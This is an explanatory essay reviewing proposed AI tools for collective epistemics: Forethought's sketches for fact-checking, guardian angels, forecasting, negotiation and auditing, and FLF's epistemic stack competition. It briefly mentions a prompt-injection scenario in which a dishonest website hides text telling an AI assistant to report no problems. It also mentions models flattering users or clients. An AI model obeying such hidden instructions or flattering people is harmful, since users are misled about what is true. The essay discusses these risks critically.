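The tools need to reach only the people whose opinion matters to the speaker, such as a politician's wavering voters or a company's investors. Expert users could pass on what they learn. Forethought compares this to weather satellites, which improve everybody's forecasts although hardly anyone looks at the data. It also suggests building the tools into browsers and social networks, or selling an "epistemic guardian angel" the way companies sell antivirus software.

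Readers worried most about distribution. *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026) announced the sketches on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Lizka is Vaintrob's user name. One commenter, mako yass, replied that browser extensions almost never become widely used, then looked it up and found that about 30% of internet users have an ad blocker. The commenter was pleasantly surprised but pointed out that ad blockers appeal to everybody and have had decades of free publicity. Another reader, Henry Stanley, was already building a Chrome extension for adding community notes to any web page, and agreed that distribution was a problem. He suggested starting with a group of users who would all annotate the same few pages, such as the top 20 posts on the technology forum Hacker News.

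A third reader proposed adding the tools to AI assistants instead. This seems the most promising route, since people already ask assistants whether things are true. But mako yass objected that the web is full of people trying to exploit any system that reads it. A dishonest site could hide text that instructs the AI to report no problems. The authors didn't reply in that discussion. Their sketch had already proposed platforms and experts as ways around the problem. That helps only if platforms want the tools, and a social network that profits from outrage may not want them.

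A commenter on *AI for epistemics* thought that most of the work needed may be on motivation, because good understanding is roughly the desire to know multiplied by the ability to find out. If that is right, better tools add very little for someone who doesn't want to know. The tools could still change what politicians say if a few voters in the middle care.

A politician in a dishonest society also loses out by being the first to be honest. One reader told Forethought that the series lacked tools to help people move together to a better equilibrium. Forethought agreed that this mattered, classed it under coordination technology and promised to discuss it further.

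### What liars would do in response

Some people will attack the tool. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes an account called Shadow of Ezra, which posted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy on X. A note refuting the story gained "helpful" status within about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost that status. Other raters may have contributed to the change, but the journalists found at least twenty more such appeals from the account and one other channel.

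Because a note needs support from both sides, one side alone will find it hard to get a note shown but can fairly easily get one removed. In the simplified model above, the note with support from both sides scored 0.52, but if thirty more people with a viewpoint of +1 rate it unhelpful, it falls to 0.24 and disappears. X's filters make removal harder. The 2022 version ignored raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdict less than 66% of the time. According to *Gaming Consensus*, Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems, so the problem is no longer confined to X.

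Liars can also move to statements that are harder to check, such as jokes, insinuations and misleading selections of true facts. Rhetoric highlighting is meant to catch some of these, but they are difficult to judge. Other liars could post anonymously, since a new account has no track record and AI makes new accounts easy to run. Forethought's description of the honest society mainly covers people who aren't anonymous, which implies that readers would have to learn to discount everyone else, including whistleblowers who need anonymity.

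Forethought points out that public figures with bad ratings might even create rival tools. Letting anyone audit the original tool would persuade people who check, but a politician's supporters may be content with the rival one.

### Disputed claims and lawsuits

Letting users choose their own sources, or marking a claim as controversial, would help keep users with different politics, but both options weaken the argument about honesty. If each camp scores politicians against its own sources, a politician who repeats a falsehood popular in her camp gets a good rating from the people whose votes she needs. If the software marks the claim as controversial, she gets no bad rating from anyone, and she can make a claim controversial by disputing it loudly enough.

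Community notes handle this by showing nothing when raters can't agree. They can still correct a lot, since even heated arguments contain old videos and invented statistics. The tools could therefore make people more honest about facts that both sides are willing to check, but have much less effect on the disputes that divide them most.

Lawsuits are a more practical danger, especially for reliability tracking. Forethought suggests that the maker publish its method and say clearly that it is only reporting the results. This probably helps but is unlikely to be a complete defence, because the maker would still be publishing that a named person said something false. If the software misjudged 3% of claims, a profile based on 300 claims would contain about nine mistakes, and a site with 1,000 such profiles would contain about 9,000. Public figures who sue in the United States have to show that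 the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, while in England the publisher generally has to prove that the statement was true.

Defending even a weak lawsuit is expensive, so a small company might quietly drop its ratings of people rich enough to sue. Readers would then see warnings mainly about people who can't afford to. Starting with internal ratings or academic abstracts would avoid much of this risk, but it would leave out the politicians and executives whose honesty the argument is about.

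## Forethought's sketches for decisions, foresight and coordination

Of the other fourteen designs in the series, five help individuals make decisions, three help people understand what is happening and what might happen next, and six help groups reach and keep agreements. Most don't rate anybody in public, so their makers would be less likely to be sued. But many need access to people's private messages, plans or bargaining positions, which creates other risks.

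### Angels on the shoulder

Forethought calls the decision aids "angels-on-the-shoulder". It judges them by whether a user still endorses a decision after having had time to think about it.

An aligned recommender would choose posts and articles that the user will be glad, days or weeks later, to have seen. It would learn this from delayed ratings, occasional interviews and requests such as "I'm looking to be challenged today". Platforms funded by advertising may block software that filters their feeds. Data is also a problem, since the recommender needs long-term ratings to improve, and few people will bother to supply them while its recommendations are poor.

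Personalised learning systems would plan a course around what someone wants to know, fit short lessons into their day and change the plan as they progress. This brings back some of the training Engelbart wanted, but in a subject the user chooses rather than in how to work with the machine. Forethought suggests starting with one piece, such as a database of good teaching materials and the people they suit.

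Deep briefing would give anyone the kind of briefing a minister gets from a good chief of staff. The software would ask about the decision, read the relevant emails, look up precedents, work out who cares about the outcome and how much power they have, and write a short brief whose sections expand on request. It would do best on fairly standard decisions, such as choosing a second-hand car, and worst on those that depend heavily on the details. A commenter on *AI for epistemics* complained that AI still couldn't give a trustworthy verdict on a paper from an unfamiliar field, and deep briefing would need to do something close to that.

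Reflection scaffolding is a proposed AI coach that mostly listens, asks questions and occasionally objects. It would refer anyone in a mental health crisis to expert help. The people who would gain most may be the least likely to try it. Forethought worries particularly about leaders of governments and AI labs, whose blind spots affect everyone else.

Endorsement is a better target than clicks, but a tool can change what its user endorses. If a recommender shows someone a single point of view for a year, they will probably come to approve of it. Forethought would combine several kinds of evidence so that the software can't simply maximise one of them. That should catch crude cases, but nearly all of the evidence comes from the same user, whose views the tool may have changed.

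### Guardian angels

A guardian angel runs in the background of a person's email, chat, documents and phone, and steps in when the person seems about to do something they will regret.

1. It reads what the user is typing, who will receive it, how the two people get on, what the user has promised and how full their calendar is. It keeps as much of this as possible on the user's own device.
2. Classifiers, which are programs that sort things into categories, look for legal, financial, security or personal trouble. Others look for signs that the user is tired, rushed or upset.
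3. Depending on how serious the problem looks, the angel does nothing, shows a small visual cue, asks a question or gives an explicit warning with reasons. It can suggest a calmer draft or a delay. If the user has agreed, it can also alert someone they trust.

*some days soon*, a short story in Owen Cotton-Barratt's newsletter based on the sketches, shows one of the sketched tools in use. An official at a foreign ministry starts an angry reply to a colleague, and the software displays a face with one raised eyebrow. The official complains to the software instead and, when it asks what the right move would be, decides to invite the colleague to a mediated discussion.

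Forethought thinks nothing about the angel is obviously out of reach, but expects building it to be a major software project. It has to work smoothly with many other programs, running a model on everything someone types may be expensive, and its warnings have to be right often enough that people leave it on.

That last requirement is hard to meet because regrettable messages are rare. Suppose someone writes 50 messages a day and regrets one in 500. An angel that catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would raise about ten false alarms every ten days, and give at most one useful warning. Ten subtle responses, such as a raised eyebrow, seem tolerable over that period, but ten explicit warnings probably don't, so it is important to keep most responses subtle. A sensible first product would be the "heated-email guard" that Forethought suggests, a plug-in for Gmail or Outlook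 that covers a single kind of mistake.

Forethought warns of "fallen angels", closely related tools that constrain or manipulate people. Which kind people get may depend on who owns the tool. The likely early customers include organisations in finance, law and healthcare, and employers and employees have different ideas of which messages are regrettable. A tool tuned to protect the firm might discourage an employee from reporting misconduct, and the optional alert to a trusted person could become a report to her manager. Forethought also expects some people to find the tool paternalistic and suggests presenting it as "catching silly mistakes", which may help sales, though someone would still have to decide what counts as a silly mistake.

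*Guardian Angels* (2026) uses the same name for a different idea, a model personalised to imitate one user's personality, values and preferences. Such a model would be useful for acting on the user's behalf because it would reflect what they want. It might be less useful for stopping them from acting rashly, since a faithful imitation of an angry official might also send an angry message.

### Forecasts on request

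Ambient superforecasting would make forecasts as easy to get as search results. The name refers to superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In an illustration from Forethought, a user asks how good UK AI will be in two years. The software then does roughly the following:

1. It turns the vague question into several that will have definite answers, perhaps with the user's help.
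2. For each one, it finds a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases that gives a starting probability.
3. It searches for other relevant information, which may include the user's private data, and adjusts the probability.
4. It summarises the results and explains how the precise questions might differ from what the user wanted to know.

The first step can easily go wrong. The software might estimate a 10% chance that a British company will have one of the world's ten best models, an 85% chance that most British firms will use AI every week, and a 60% chance that the country will have doubled its computing power. Which estimate matters depends on why the user asked, and an average of the three would be useless.

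In February 2026, Forethought judged that current AI systems were comparable to strong human forecasters. It argued that even a mediocre system could be useful, because most people rely on intuition and pundits. Developers could also learn from each system's track record which kinds of questions it handles well.

A forecasting tool can be well calibrated overall but unreliable on unusual questions. Suppose it gives each of 100 events a 90% chance, and 90 of them happen, so its calibration looks perfect. If 90 of the questions were routine and 84 of those events happened, then only 6 of the 10 unusual ones did. The tool was badly overconfident on the questions where its users had the least other evidence. Forethought raises this problem, noting that some of the most important questions are those where past cases help least. It wants the tool to warn users about subjects where its record is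 weaker, but a truly new subject has no record on which to base a warning.

The tool in *some days soon* handles uncertainty well. It gives a 90% interval of 16 to 23 months for the arrival of autonomous taxis in the user's city, but a very wide interval for the arrival of AI in contract disputes, which depends on politics. Real users may find wide intervals disappointing and switch to a rival tool that gives narrower ones.

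Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main customers for the strategic tools it sketches, at least at first. Someone inside the organisation would have to risk their reputation by adopting them. That could be an obstacle for forecasting, because a department head may not want a record that the software gave her project a 30% chance of success.

### Possible futures and hidden motives

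Scenario planning on tap would explore what might happen after a decision. The user describes a situation and a proposed action. Language models play the main people and organisations, and another model acts as a "game master" that determines the results of their choices. The software runs this simulation hundreds of times and reports how often each outcome occurred and which moments were decisive.

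Running the simulation many times can make its results look more precise than they are. If the game master overrates economic sanctions, it will do so in every run, and a finding that the government backs down 72% of the time will reflect that bias more than how the government would behave. Forethought proposes testing the method through past-casting and comparing near-term scenarios with expert forecasts. It admits that neither check can fully settle whether the scenarios capture reality or are just coherent stories.

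A foresight practitioner told Forethought that the main value of scenario planning often comes from bringing the relevant people together to think about the future for a while. Automating it could make them worse at imagining possibilities and miss options that only they would have thought of. Forethought was sympathetic and favoured tools that enable much more planning, but the practitioner doubted that busy organisations would use the saved time for more planning. This doubt seems justified, since *Deep Future*, which describes a scenario-planning agent supported by the Future of Life Foundation, advertises a multi-day analysis in 15 minutes, and a manager could easily take that as a reason to cancel the workshop.

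Automated OSINT (open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information) deals with the present. Someone reading about a company's announcement could click on it to see what the company stands to gain and what the announcement suggests about things it hasn't disclosed. Plausible theories about motives are easy to produce but hard to check, so one version from Forethought would show which evidence supports which theory and let readers enter their own starting beliefs.

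Suppose a company blames a foreign government for a hack, its rivals blame an employee, and the evidence is three times as likely if an employee did it. A reader who gave the employee theory a 50% chance should now give it 75%, and one who gave it 20% should now give it about 43%. They still disagree, but they can see that this is because they started with different beliefs. The factor of three is also a judgement, and a company that expects this kind of analysis has more reason to choose carefully what it reveals. Forethought guesses that there is enough unused public information for a tool that does this analysis to do more good than harm, but is not confident.

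### Finding partners and reaching decisions

A fast facilitation tool would privately interview 3 to 300 people, map where they agree and disagree, then propose a decision and revise it until it has broad support. It would do more than Talk to the City, which ends with a report. An AI mediator called the Habermas Machine did a version of fast facilitation in 2024.

In *some days soon*, a family plans a holiday this way, and people can be honest because the rest of the family isn't listening. But the software has two children's ages wrong, which affects the activities it suggests and possibly the dates. A relative notices the mistake, but in a group of 300, people may each assume that someone else has checked.

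Background networking, which Forethought first called "magic network", would introduce people who ought to know each other. Software would use each person's posts, emails and chatbot history to build a private profile of what they want, then search other people's profiles for possible matches. Companies and governments could exploit the profiles if too many others can see them, while complete privacy would let criminals use the service to find partners. Forethought suggests filters on who sees what, but doesn't know how best to solve this problem. A tool for one community would be easier to start, since its members already have something in common and the network would need fewer people to be useful.

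### Negotiating through a trusted system

In automated negotiation, each party's AI delegate reads the background documents, asks its client about important uncertainties and chooses a strategy. The delegates then negotiate through a neutral mediator, which can receive secrets from each side without passing them on. The mediator looks for deals that everyone would like, and the delegates take the best ones back to their clients and explain why a better deal would be hard to get.

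Forethought considers some of this quite hard, because high-stakes talks need better security than is possible today, and nobody knows how to make a delegate reliably pursue its client's real interests when flattering the client is easier. It suggests practising on low-stakes matters, such as setting the temperature of an office.

The simplest possible mediator reports only whether a deal is possible. Suppose the owner of a boat won't sell for less than £60,000 and a buyer will pay up to £80,000. Each tells the trusted system their limit, and it replies that a deal is possible. The seller learns that the buyer would pay at least £60,000, and the buyer learns that the seller would accept £80,000 or less, but neither learns the other's limit. The system must allow only one attempt, because a seller who could keep trying different minimums would need only seven answers to narrow the buyer's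 limit from a range of £100,000 to less than £800.

The two still have to settle on a price, which gives both of them a reason to lie. If the system sets the price halfway between their stated limits and both are honest, the price is £70,000. If the seller instead claims a minimum of £70,000, she gets £75,000. But if the buyer also claims a maximum of £65,000, the system finds no deal, and they lose a sale that would have left them £20,000 better off in total. Letting them negotiate the price themselves doesn't remove the reason to lie. A seller who claims a minimum of £75,000 and hears that a deal exists knows she can hold out for at least that much.

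In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no set of rules fully solves this. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller. Each knows only their own limit, the two limits are independent, and the possible ranges overlap, so neither can be sure in advance whether a deal makes sense. Under these conditions, no system can do all of the following:

- make honesty the best strategy for each party when the other is honest
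- ensure that neither party expects to lose by taking part
- operate without money from outside
- complete every sale in which the buyer values the item more than the seller does

The table assumes that each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100,000.

| Rule | Result for the boat | Share of possible gains achieved, on average | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway price, both honest | sale at £70,000 | 100% | each party gains by exaggerating |
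| Halfway price, both exaggerate strategically | no sale | 84% | misses deals when the limits are less than £25,000 apart |
| Price fixed at £50,000 beforehand | no sale | 75% | misses deals when either party rejects that price |
| Buyer pays the seller's minimum, seller gets the buyer's maximum | sale, buyer pays £60,000 and seller gets £80,000 | 100% | an outsider has to provide £20,000 |

In the second row, the seller does best by asking for £65,000 and the buyer by offering about £61,700. For these ranges, no system that satisfies the first three conditions can achieve more than 84% on average. Smarter delegates can't raise this limit, because if they exaggerate on their clients' behalf, the delegates and mediator together are just another system to which the theorem applies.

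Forethought accepts that such "impossibility theorems" limit its design. It aims for a mediator where lying rarely helps, helps only a little, or helps only in situations that are hard to recognise. AI could also make the theorem's assumptions less accurate. If the mediator can read the seller's correspondence and see that she nearly accepted £62,000 last month, her limit is no longer entirely private. This works less well for governments, whose real limits may be unwritten and known only to a few leaders. Two states with excellent delegates could therefore still fail to agree on a treaty that both would have preferred to none.

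### Settling disputes and checking promises

The February overview put the three remaining designs in a separate group called "assurance and privacy". Many deals fail when nobody can enforce or check them, so the forum version of the series lists these designs under coordination tools, and the April article also treats them as ways to help people coordinate.

Arbitration is the most commercial of the three. If settling a dispute over a £2,000 job costs £5,000, the contract hardly protects anyone. Forethought proposes letting parties agree in their contract to take disputes to an AI adjudicator. The adjudicator would confirm its reading of the contract with both parties at the start. If a dispute arose, it would collect evidence, consider the case from several viewpoints and explain its ruling. It could also release money held in escrow. A party unhappy with the ruling could pay a small fee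 for a deeper automated review, pay more for human auditors, and eventually go to court. Current models can do basic versions of most of this, but they struggle with conflicting digital evidence about events in the physical world, and nobody can yet verify that they are neutral. In a cautious first trial, the AI would decide cases alongside human arbitrators, and only the human rulings would be binding.

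Confidential monitoring lets two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor. The auditor reads one organisation's records, requests anything that seems missing, and reports its answers to agreed questions and how trustworthy its access seemed. The operator then deletes the data. An organisation could try to fool the auditor with fake records, so Forethought suggests first building a system that tries to distinguish real environments from fake ones. Forethought considers this design technically difficult because the most useful versions need very high reliability.

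Those versions include checks on AI development. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises *Racing to Ruin*, a game-theory paper that identifies trust and transparency as what rival AI firms need to slow down together. An auditor could provide transparency, but only if the firms already trusted the auditor. In the story *some days soon*, countries negotiating over AI plan to get around this problem with a short moratorium and rough checks on computing power, which would work for a year or two while they jointly build auditors they can all trust. The narrator notes that nobody likes the plan's dependence on technology that doesn't exist yet.

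Structured transparency would apply similar software to public institutions, which may not want it. AI systems would compare an institution's public claims with its internal records and flag mismatches, without releasing the records. Forethought cites the UK Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Existing oversight bodies could use a simple version on data they already receive, but continuous access would probably need new laws. An institution could falsify the data it hands over. A false alarm could also ruin an honest institution's reputation, so the sketch suggests a right to respond with further data.

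The April article also describes two technologies that support the others: the AI delegate and "charter tech". Charter tech reads a constitution or company charter, predicts how people might abuse its rules, and proposes safer ones. For example, it might find that a rule requiring two-thirds of the board to be present lets just over a third of the members block a decision by staying away. The twelve newest papers on Forethought's *Our research* page are about other subjects.

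### What "defence-favoured" means, and whether it is enough

Forethought calls its coordination tools "defence-favoured" but gives no formal test. In effect, the term describes versions that help people protect themselves from abuse of power more than they help the abusers. Openness and wide access matter most. For instance, charter tech is dangerous if only a would-be autocrat can use it to find loopholes, but much safer if opponents can find and close them first.

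The test is hardest to apply to confidential monitoring. Cartels often collapse because members secretly undercut one another. To prevent this, five cement companies could hire an auditor to read everyone's invoices and report only whether each had kept to the agreed price. Two AI companies that had promised to delay a dangerous experiment would want a similar service. Making the auditor more accurate or more discreet helps both groups, so somebody has to decide which agreements it may check. One option is a register of clients and audit questions that competition authorities can read. This would deter most cartels while revealing little about honest firms' secrets. Forethought doesn't propose such a register, and its general advice to run projects thoughtfully won't bind other companies that build auditors.

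The safeguards against surveillance are more specific. Guardian angels would keep data on the user's device where possible, auditors would delete what they had read, and later versions might prove which code is running on the hardware. These measures protect users fairly well against outsiders, but less well against an employer who owns the device. A commenter on Forethought's article also argued that power will go to whoever controls the systems people use to settle agreements, much as it goes to the owners of financial infrastructure. For example, a mediator used by most companies in an industry would know nearly all of their negotiating limits. Open code would show how the mediator handled this information, and if several mediators competed, each would know less.

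Forethought's sketches give dependence the least attention. Forethought wants its decision aids to inform people and leave the choice to them, and mentions the danger of humanity gradually losing control by delegating too much. But an official who gets an excellent briefing before every decision may stop learning how to do the research herself, even if she still makes the final choice. The evidence on this is still weak. *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI's Negative Impacts* reports studies that tentatively link AI use with a gradual loss of personal agency, but describes the associations as largely correlational. Asking users whether they endorse their decisions wouldn't detect the problem, since people can be happy with a tool they depend on. Builders could get better evidence by withdrawing the tool from some volunteers for a few weeks and comparing their decisions in that period with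 the ones they made before they had it.

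## The Future of Life Foundation's project menus and epistemic stack

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) and people close to it gave builders projects to choose from, with a deadline and some money, whereas Forethought published sketches and left readers to decide whether to build anything. The first menus listed small, separate tools, but by 2026 FLF was asking for parts of one shared system, the epistemic stack.

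### A menu for one day's work

*Hackathon categories* (2025) lists eight ideas that Owen Cotton-Barratt, Raymond Douglas and Ben Goldhaber prepared for a hackathon held that year by Elicit and Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. Forethought took up six of them in some form within about a year. Cotton-Barratt worked on both the hackathon list and Forethought's, so the overlap is only weak evidence that the ideas are good.

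| Idea | What a team would build | Closest match in Forethought's sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Honest Friend | a reviewer that finds the worst flaws in a draft and explains them kindly | none |
| Crux Finder | software that interviews two people separately and works out why they disagree | fast facilitation |
| Value-of-information forecasting | an AI forecaster that gives people credit for useful information | none |
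| Argument Parser | a tool that separates a text's assumptions, evidence and conclusions | rhetoric highlighting |
| Factual Claim Identifier | a list of a text's factual claims, with their sources | provenance tracing |
| Community Notes for Everything | context for any passage on any website | community notes for everything |
| Pedantry Metrics | a score for how precisely true a model's answers are | epistemic virtue evals |
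| Sycophancy Evals | a public ranking of how much models flatter their users | epistemic virtue evals |

Most entries describe how to start. For example, a model that reviews its user's essay tends to hold back criticism, so Honest Friend would first get a harsh critique, perhaps by telling the model that an enemy wrote the essay. A second, sympathetic persona would then make sure the writer understood the criticism.

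Pedantry Metrics proposes a unit called the Lie, equal to one blatant, unambiguous falsehood. Software would check each possible meaning of a sentence, as in Forethought's later "pedantic mode", and then combine the results into a score. For example, "this lock can't be picked" might mean that nobody can pick it or that ordinary burglars can't. If only the weaker meaning is true and the stronger one gets 30% of the weight, the sentence scores 0.3 Lies.

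About 40 people came to the hackathon and built nine projects in eight hours. The three winners, which shared $10,000, were a tool that highlights passages commenters dispute, one that looks for serious errors in research papers, and one that lays out a decision as a table of weighted factors. According to Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, the organisers weren't sure they had made great use of the list, and saw no clear path to deployment for the projects. In his opening speech, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit asked how anyone could tell whether a tool improves people's thinking or is just fun to play with.

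The Future of Life Foundation's (FLF's) fellowship that summer gave fellows twelve weeks for a project, at the end of which they could present their work to possible funders, including FLF. Its menu was much broader, covering tools to help people understand what is happening, make decisions they won't regret and coordinate with one another. Forethought later published sketches for all three purposes. In early 2026, a fellowship organiser told a reader of Forethought's newsletter that people were still working on several of the fellowship projects, some with FLF's support.

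### One claim, layer by layer

A hackathon prototype usually helps one person with one text, and the next person to investigate the same subject has to start again. Goldhaber and his FLF colleague Oly Sourbut designed the epistemic stack to preserve the work of each investigation. They propose a simple shared format in which any software can record where a claim came from, what supports it and what objections people have raised. The stack has three layers: ingestion, structure and assessment.

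Suppose a news article claims that the COVID-19 epidemic began at the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan.

**Ingestion** gathers the sources and records who produced them and how. Software might follow the article's link to a 2022 paper in *Science* by Michael Worobey and colleagues, who mapped the homes of 155 people who fell ill in December 2019. They took the locations from maps in a report by a joint mission of China and the World Health Organization. The software would store these documents and the links between them. If ten other articles cited the same paper, a reader could see that they all depend on one set of maps.

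Sources also need some proof that they are genuine. For a minor claim, the author's reputation may be enough, while a leaked document might need a cryptographic signature.

**Structure** records how the claims relate. Goldhaber and Sourbut divide this into inference, which covers what each claim rests on, and discourse, which covers how people have challenged or refined it. A simplified record for the market claim might look like this:

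| Claim | What it rests on | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| The known December cases centred on the market | locations read off the mission's maps | the maps include only the cases that doctors found |
| The epidemic itself centred on the market | the known cases | investigators may have searched harder near the market |
| People first spread the virus there | the centre of the epidemic | someone infected elsewhere may have brought it to a crowded place |
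| The virus came from an animal on sale there | early spread at the market, and records of live wild animals for sale | nobody has found an infected animal from the market |

Two people who reject the news article's claim may disagree with different rows. One might think the search was biased, while the other might accept the map but think a laboratory worker carried the virus to the market. In an ordinary argument, they would appear to be on the same side.

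The same fact can also support opposite conclusions. Patients with no known link to the market lived closer to it, on average, than patients who had one. Worobey and colleagues see this as a sign that the virus spread from the market into the surrounding neighbourhood, while the physicist Michael Weissman thinks it suggests that investigators found cases by looking near the market. The discourse record would attach both readings to the fact, so that anyone who cites it for one side also sees the other reading.

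**Assessment** is where somebody decides what to believe. Goldhaber and Sourbut want assessment to happen as late as possible, in whatever application the reader is using, because people have different questions and trust different sources. The layers underneath would contain as few judgments as possible.

Here is how that might work, with invented numbers. If investigators searched evenly, they had an 80% chance of seeing cases centred on the market if the epidemic began there, and a 4% chance if it began elsewhere. The map would then multiply the odds of a market origin by 20. But if they searched mainly near the market, they had an 80% chance of seeing the same pattern either way, and the map is worthless as evidence. For a reader who gives the biased search a probability *b*, the map multiplies the odds by

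0.8 / ((1 − *b*) × 0.04 + *b* × 0.8)

| Probability of a biased search | The map multiplies the odds by | Conclusion, for a reader who started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 95% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 87% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% |

All three readers can use the same record and see that they disagree about how investigators searched. Few people would want to enter probabilities themselves, and Goldhaber and Sourbut think earlier tools failed to scale partly because they were too rigid about explicit probabilities. They expect most people to benefit from the stack through AI assistants, news sites and other software.

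### Keeping the record usable

People could add to the discourse record but not delete from it. Someone trying to bury an objection by calling it irrelevant or attacking whoever made it would only add another entry. This protects against censorship, but a campaign using a language model could still flood the record by attaching a thousand plausible objections to every row, and software would then have to choose which ones to show. Goldhaber and Sourbut acknowledge that editorial bias can return whenever someone summarises the record.

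The essay suggests two ways to run the stack. In one, organisations similar to public libraries could each maintain the records on a subject, while outsiders endorse or criticise them. In the other, anyone could contribute, and readers' software would filter the contributions by reputation. Libraries would be easier for newcomers to trust but would give propagandists an obvious target. The open version is harder to take over but depends on a reputation system that would need protection from fake accounts. The essay acknowledges that even a cult could run its own version of the stack.

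One reader of the essay objected that much of passing on knowledge is explaining concepts, which aren't true or false. This seems right, and it limits what a graph of claims can hold. The table above, for example, makes sense only to someone who already understands why a biased search matters.

Goldhaber and Sourbut think distribution and uptake are plausibly the biggest challenge. They suggest that philanthropy fund the shared parts of the stack and that institutions supply the computing power for investigations they care about.

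### Why COVID-19, black holes and eggs

In 2026 FLF set aside about $200,000 for a competition to find good ways of building such knowledge bases with AI. It thought existing deep-research tools and AI-written personal wikis mostly produced results that suited one investigator but that others couldn't easily combine or extend. Entrants could focus on improving a single component and had until 19 July to submit. FLF gave them a question for each layer: how to turn messy sources into something software can reason over, how to record how claims relate to each other, and how to decide what to believe or look at next.

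FLF chose three cases that are difficult in different ways.

The origin of COVID-19 is disputed and important, and has an unusually rich public record. In early 2024 Saar Wilf, who founded the analysis company Rootclaim, debated Peter Miller for $100,000. After more than 15 hours, both expert judges decided that the virus had probably spread from animals, as Miller had argued. Rootclaim believes it lost partly because the format favoured the debater who had memorised more. A good knowledge base would reduce that advantage by letting both sides look things up. FLF thought the material was very hard to navigate, even with recordings, written decisions and long discussions available.

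The second case asks whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. Physicists consider it settled that it could not, so the task is to show what their confidence depends on. One familiar argument is that cosmic rays have hit the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without harm. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the planet, while a slower one from the collider might stay. Physicists therefore also point to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have survived even though they are dense enough to stop the fast black holes. A tool that reported only the cosmic-ray argument would reach the right answer but leave out an important step in the reasoning.

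Whether eggs are healthy is an everyday question, but much of the difficulty is working out what it means. The answer may depend on who is eating the eggs, how many they eat, and whether they would otherwise eat porridge or bacon, so a tool built around a single yes-or-no claim would handle the question badly. FLF hoped the case would represent a huge number of other vague questions. It also planned to judge the methods on further cases, so that entrants couldn't just prepare three good answers.

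### How analyses can differ by 23 orders of magnitude

FLF pointed out that six Bayesian analyses of the COVID-19 evidence spanned 23 orders of magnitude, which means that the highest odds were about 10²³ times the lowest. A Bayesian analysis starts with the odds before looking at the evidence, then multiplies them by a factor for each piece:

final odds = starting odds × factor₁ × factor₂ × … × factorₙ

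Disagreements multiply as well. Suppose two analysts start with the same odds and consider twelve pieces of evidence. One thinks each piece is nine times as likely if the virus came from an animal, and the other thinks each is nine times as likely if the virus came from a laboratory. Neither judgment is outrageous for any single piece, but they differ by a factor of 81 each time. After twelve pieces, the analysts' odds differ by a factor of 81¹², or about 8 × 10²², which is nearly 23 orders of magnitude.

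Real analysts are unlikely to disagree so consistently, but a mistake in the method can push many factors the same way. For example, analysts might treat pieces of evidence as independent when they all share a weakness. Suppose the earlier formula applies separately to where patients lived, how many of them were market traders, and traces of the virus on market stalls. Each then contributes a factor of 20 if the search was even and is uninformative if it was biased.

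| How the analyst treats a biased search | Combined factor from three pieces |
|---|---|
| Ignores the possibility | 8,000 |
| Gives it a 10% chance, separately for each piece | about 330 |
| Gives it a 10% chance of affecting all three at once | about 10 |

The first and last analysts agree about everything except this one doubt, and they already differ by a factor of 800.

Extreme probabilities can distort the result even more. An analyst who gives some coincidence a one-in-ten-billion probability can move the result by ten orders of magnitude, although the chance that the analyst misunderstood the biology is far larger. If an analysis has a 1% chance of containing a mistake that makes it worthless, and even odds would be right in that case, it can't justify final odds above about 200 to 1, whatever the multiplication gives.

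The starting odds can also differ, depending on whether one asks how often laboratories leak or how often new viruses emerge in cities with a coronavirus laboratory.

The figure of 23 depends only on the two most extreme analyses, so the other four may have been much closer together. Still, a final number from any of the six is of little use without the steps behind it. If an epistemic stack recorded every factor and the assumptions it shares with others, readers and analysts could see which ones produced most of the gap, though the analysts might still disagree.

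### What entries had to beat

Before scoring an entry, judges had to check what an off-the-shelf deep-research tool, or a careful investigation with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, produced on the same question. *Judging Criteria* required entries to be "meaningfully better than that". This baseline is sensible because anyone with a subscription can already get a long report on eggs, with citations.

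The criteria also covered whether a method works on other kinds of cases, whether another team could extend its results, whether it improves with better models, and whether it resists deliberately misleading sources. FLF told judges to try each tool on a question they were curious about, and to prefer a clear method with a rough prototype to a polished one whose workings they couldn't follow.

This doesn't fully answer Stuhlmüller's question from the hackathon. A judge may find a map of the COVID-19 debate very helpful without getting any closer to the truth. The black-hole case would allow a stricter test, since physicists broadly agree on the answer. FLF could give some people an entrant's tool and others an ordinary deep-research report, then ask both groups which steps the safety argument needs.

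### The awards and one entrant's experience

On 1 October 2026 FLF announced more than $200,000 in awards and said it was still investing in the area. The call had capped each prize at $50,000, so at least five entries must have won if all of this was prize money. The criteria set three tiers: "Promising" for $5,000 to $15,000, "Strong" for up to $35,000 and "Transformative" for up to $50,000.

Bruce Lewis won $5,000 in the lowest tier for work on HowTruthful, a website he had already been developing. Each page shows one statement, a five-point scale for rating its truth, and the arguments for and against it. Each argument has its own page with the same layout. In *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest*, Lewis (2026) writes that he had rejected every idea for adding AI because he didn't want people to outsource their judgement. He changed his mind because FLF separated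 ingestion, structure and assessment into layers. He decided to let AI do the first two under supervision and to leave assessment entirely to people.

His entry was a set of instructions that an AI agent can follow to turn documents and YouTube videos into linked statements. Each statement from a video includes a link to the moment the speaker made it. The agent also has to make each statement understandable on its own, so "it looks blue" becomes "the sky looks blue".

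The judges wrote more about Lewis's website than about the AI instructions. They disagreed about the interface, which they described as a theme of the competition, and some found its minimalism charming. They also wanted "a bit more meat on the backend", so that many people could use HowTruthful together. Lewis took the verdict as confirmation that the interface is what matters. The complaint about the backend seems more important, because the stack is meant to let people build on one another's work, and his entry kept each user's opinions on their own device.

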